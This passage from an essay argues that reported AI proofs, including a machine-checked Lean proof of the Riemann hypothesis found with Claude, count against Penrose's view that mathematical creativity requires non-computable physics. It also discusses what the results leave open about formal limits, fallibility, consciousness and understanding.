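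On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with Claude, the company's AI model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups verified the proof the next day.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and recalls how recent this is. A few years earlier, people mocked such models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. In the middle of 2025, the headline news was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high-school students.

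These results count heavily against the idea that creative mathematics needs non-computable physics. The systems are programs running on digital chips, and they solved problems that had defeated expert mathematicians for decades. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians will need time to assess how original the proof is. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many familiar ideas, but that the new proof's methods seemed very different on first impression.

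The Riemann proof is less clear evidence than the October results because Alpöge contributed to it. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account, in which he had the idea of combining two approaches and found the right setting for it, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. Someone could therefore attribute the decisive insight to Alpöge, but no such explanation works for the hundreds of problems that an AI solved from a single prompt.

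The record also weakens Penrose's argument from evolution. He argues that natural selection gave us a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-algorithmic, rather than an algorithm for advanced mathematics. At the 2016 symposium he suggested that this argument could replace the one from Gödel's theorem. Claude is a general-purpose model, not one designed for number theory, so it is an example of what the argument assumed could not exist, an algorithm with broad abilities that extend to advanced mathematics.

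### What the results leave untouched

None of this refutes the formal claim about idealised mathematicians. Lean is a formal system, so if it is consistent, there is a true arithmetical statement that no AI can prove in it. Penrose claims that an ideal human mathematician is free of every such limit, and no finite list of achievements by machines or people can settle that.

Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody could judge was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. Mathematicians now know, with the help of a machine, that this system is consistent. But they relied on the axioms of the proof assistant Lean, and they accept without a proof in Lean that those axioms are consistent. AI systems can make the same kind of assumption.

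AI systems make mistakes, as people do. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, and none of the three had a Lean proof. Penrose's first argument applies only to algorithms that mathematicians know to be sound, and nobody knows that about these models. Turing had made a similar point in reply to the Gödel argument, when he said that an intelligent machine could not also be infallible.

The results also do not show that the systems are conscious, because a machine could produce a valid proof without feeling anything. A person does not need to be able to prove anything to be fully conscious.

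Penrose could reply that the machines find proofs without understanding them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* gives him some support. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is about why things are true, which this proof does not explain.

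This is a fair criticism of the current proof, but a poor defence of Penrose's theory. A proof can be hard to read and still contain good ideas, and Alpöge says he expected one of Claude's suggestions to astonish other mathematicians. More importantly, accepting this reply means giving up the claim that proving such theorems requires understanding. If a machine can settle the Riemann hypothesis without understanding, then AGI may not need understanding either, and Penrose is left with Searle's view that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything.

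He could also reply that the understanding came from people. AI models learn from human mathematics, just as someone with understanding would have had to compile the lookup table. But unlike a table, which contains only the answers someone put into it, these models proved theorems that no human had proved. If an algorithm can learn enough from human writing to go beyond it, a machine would not need non-computable physics to build on people's understanding, even if that understanding has a non-computable origin.
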